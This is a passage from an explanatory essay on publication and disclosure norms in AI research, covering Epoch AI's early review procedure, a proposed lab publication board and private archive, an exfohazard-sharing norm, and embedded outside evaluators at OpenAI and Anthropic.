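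Epoch AI used a lighter procedure when it launched in 2022. Staff announced what they intended to publish, and colleagues could object. A member of the group recalled three in-depth discussions about specific publications, none of which led to substantial changes. On at least three other occasions, the group dropped a project or removed information to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The procedure seems to have worked mainly by making people think about harm before they had written much. This account is only one person's recollection of the group's early days, and no public evidence shows whether Epoch AI still uses the procedure.

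In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (2023), Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed a formal review for AI labs. A board with members from a lab's technical safety, governance and security teams would read papers that could contribute to a catastrophe. It could recommend publication, partial publication or secrecy, and the lab could decide whether the board's advice was binding. At the publication rates of the time, Wasil and colleagues expected perhaps three to ten decisions to need a full review. Researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about possible harms, effects on competition between labs and alternatives to full disclosure.

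When it is unclear whether a result should be published, Wasil and colleagues suggest recording it in a private archive with the date of discovery. The lab would publish the result once another team published something similar enough, or could choose to publish after a fixed time. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the 17th century, which established his priority without revealing the law. The archive would remove one motive for rushing to publish, though the scientists would still have to share the credit.

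The team acknowledges several weaknesses. Reviewers may fear retaliation if they oppose a paper their managers want published, researchers may treat the questionnaire as a formality, and someone has to decide what counts as similar. The archive would also delay safety findings unless the lab made exceptions. Several labs review papers internally, but none appears to have adopted the whole proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work.

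Rules inside one organisation do not settle what people may do with results that others tell them in confidence. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* suggests that they should not pass on anything those others consider an "exfohazard", meaning information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if it spreads widely. Suppose a researcher worried about runaway AI describes a training idea to a colleague who worries only about terrorists and thinks the idea is harmless. If the colleague feels free to repeat it, researchers will soon stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them about the dangers.

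Under the norm, the colleague must keep the idea secret until they would have learned it another way. Someone who already knew the idea may speak freely, so nobody can silence others by declaring a familiar fact dangerous. Only the fears of the person who shared the idea count, which addresses a commenter's objection that people should not have to obey every stranger's fears. The norm is hard to apply because people cannot know when they would have found the idea themselves, and hearing it may steer their research towards it. It also depends on trust, and nobody seems to have measured how many people follow it.

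### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab and report on its risks, while the lab removes details it considers too sensitive. They can give the public a useful finding without revealing the dangerous or valuable secret behind it. For instance, METR and Redwood could tell the public about a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring without publishing their full report.

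The terms vary widely. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026, each sent one researcher for about three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

Anthropic agreed to more open terms in October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly question these redactions if it does not reveal the redacted information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is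 reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

Anthropic's arrangement was still operating in late 2026. OpenAI's pilot ended in August, but it produced more visible results than any of the other rules, because OpenAI worked to fix the flaws that the evaluators found. METR's acceleration study, which was separate from the embedded programme, shows how much redactions can remove. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

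The labs also choose their evaluators. METR accepts no payment for its work, but it depends on companies for access to their models. Amodei wants a law requiring frontier labs to have embedded evaluators. Until there is one, he hopes competition will spread good practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading lab, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.
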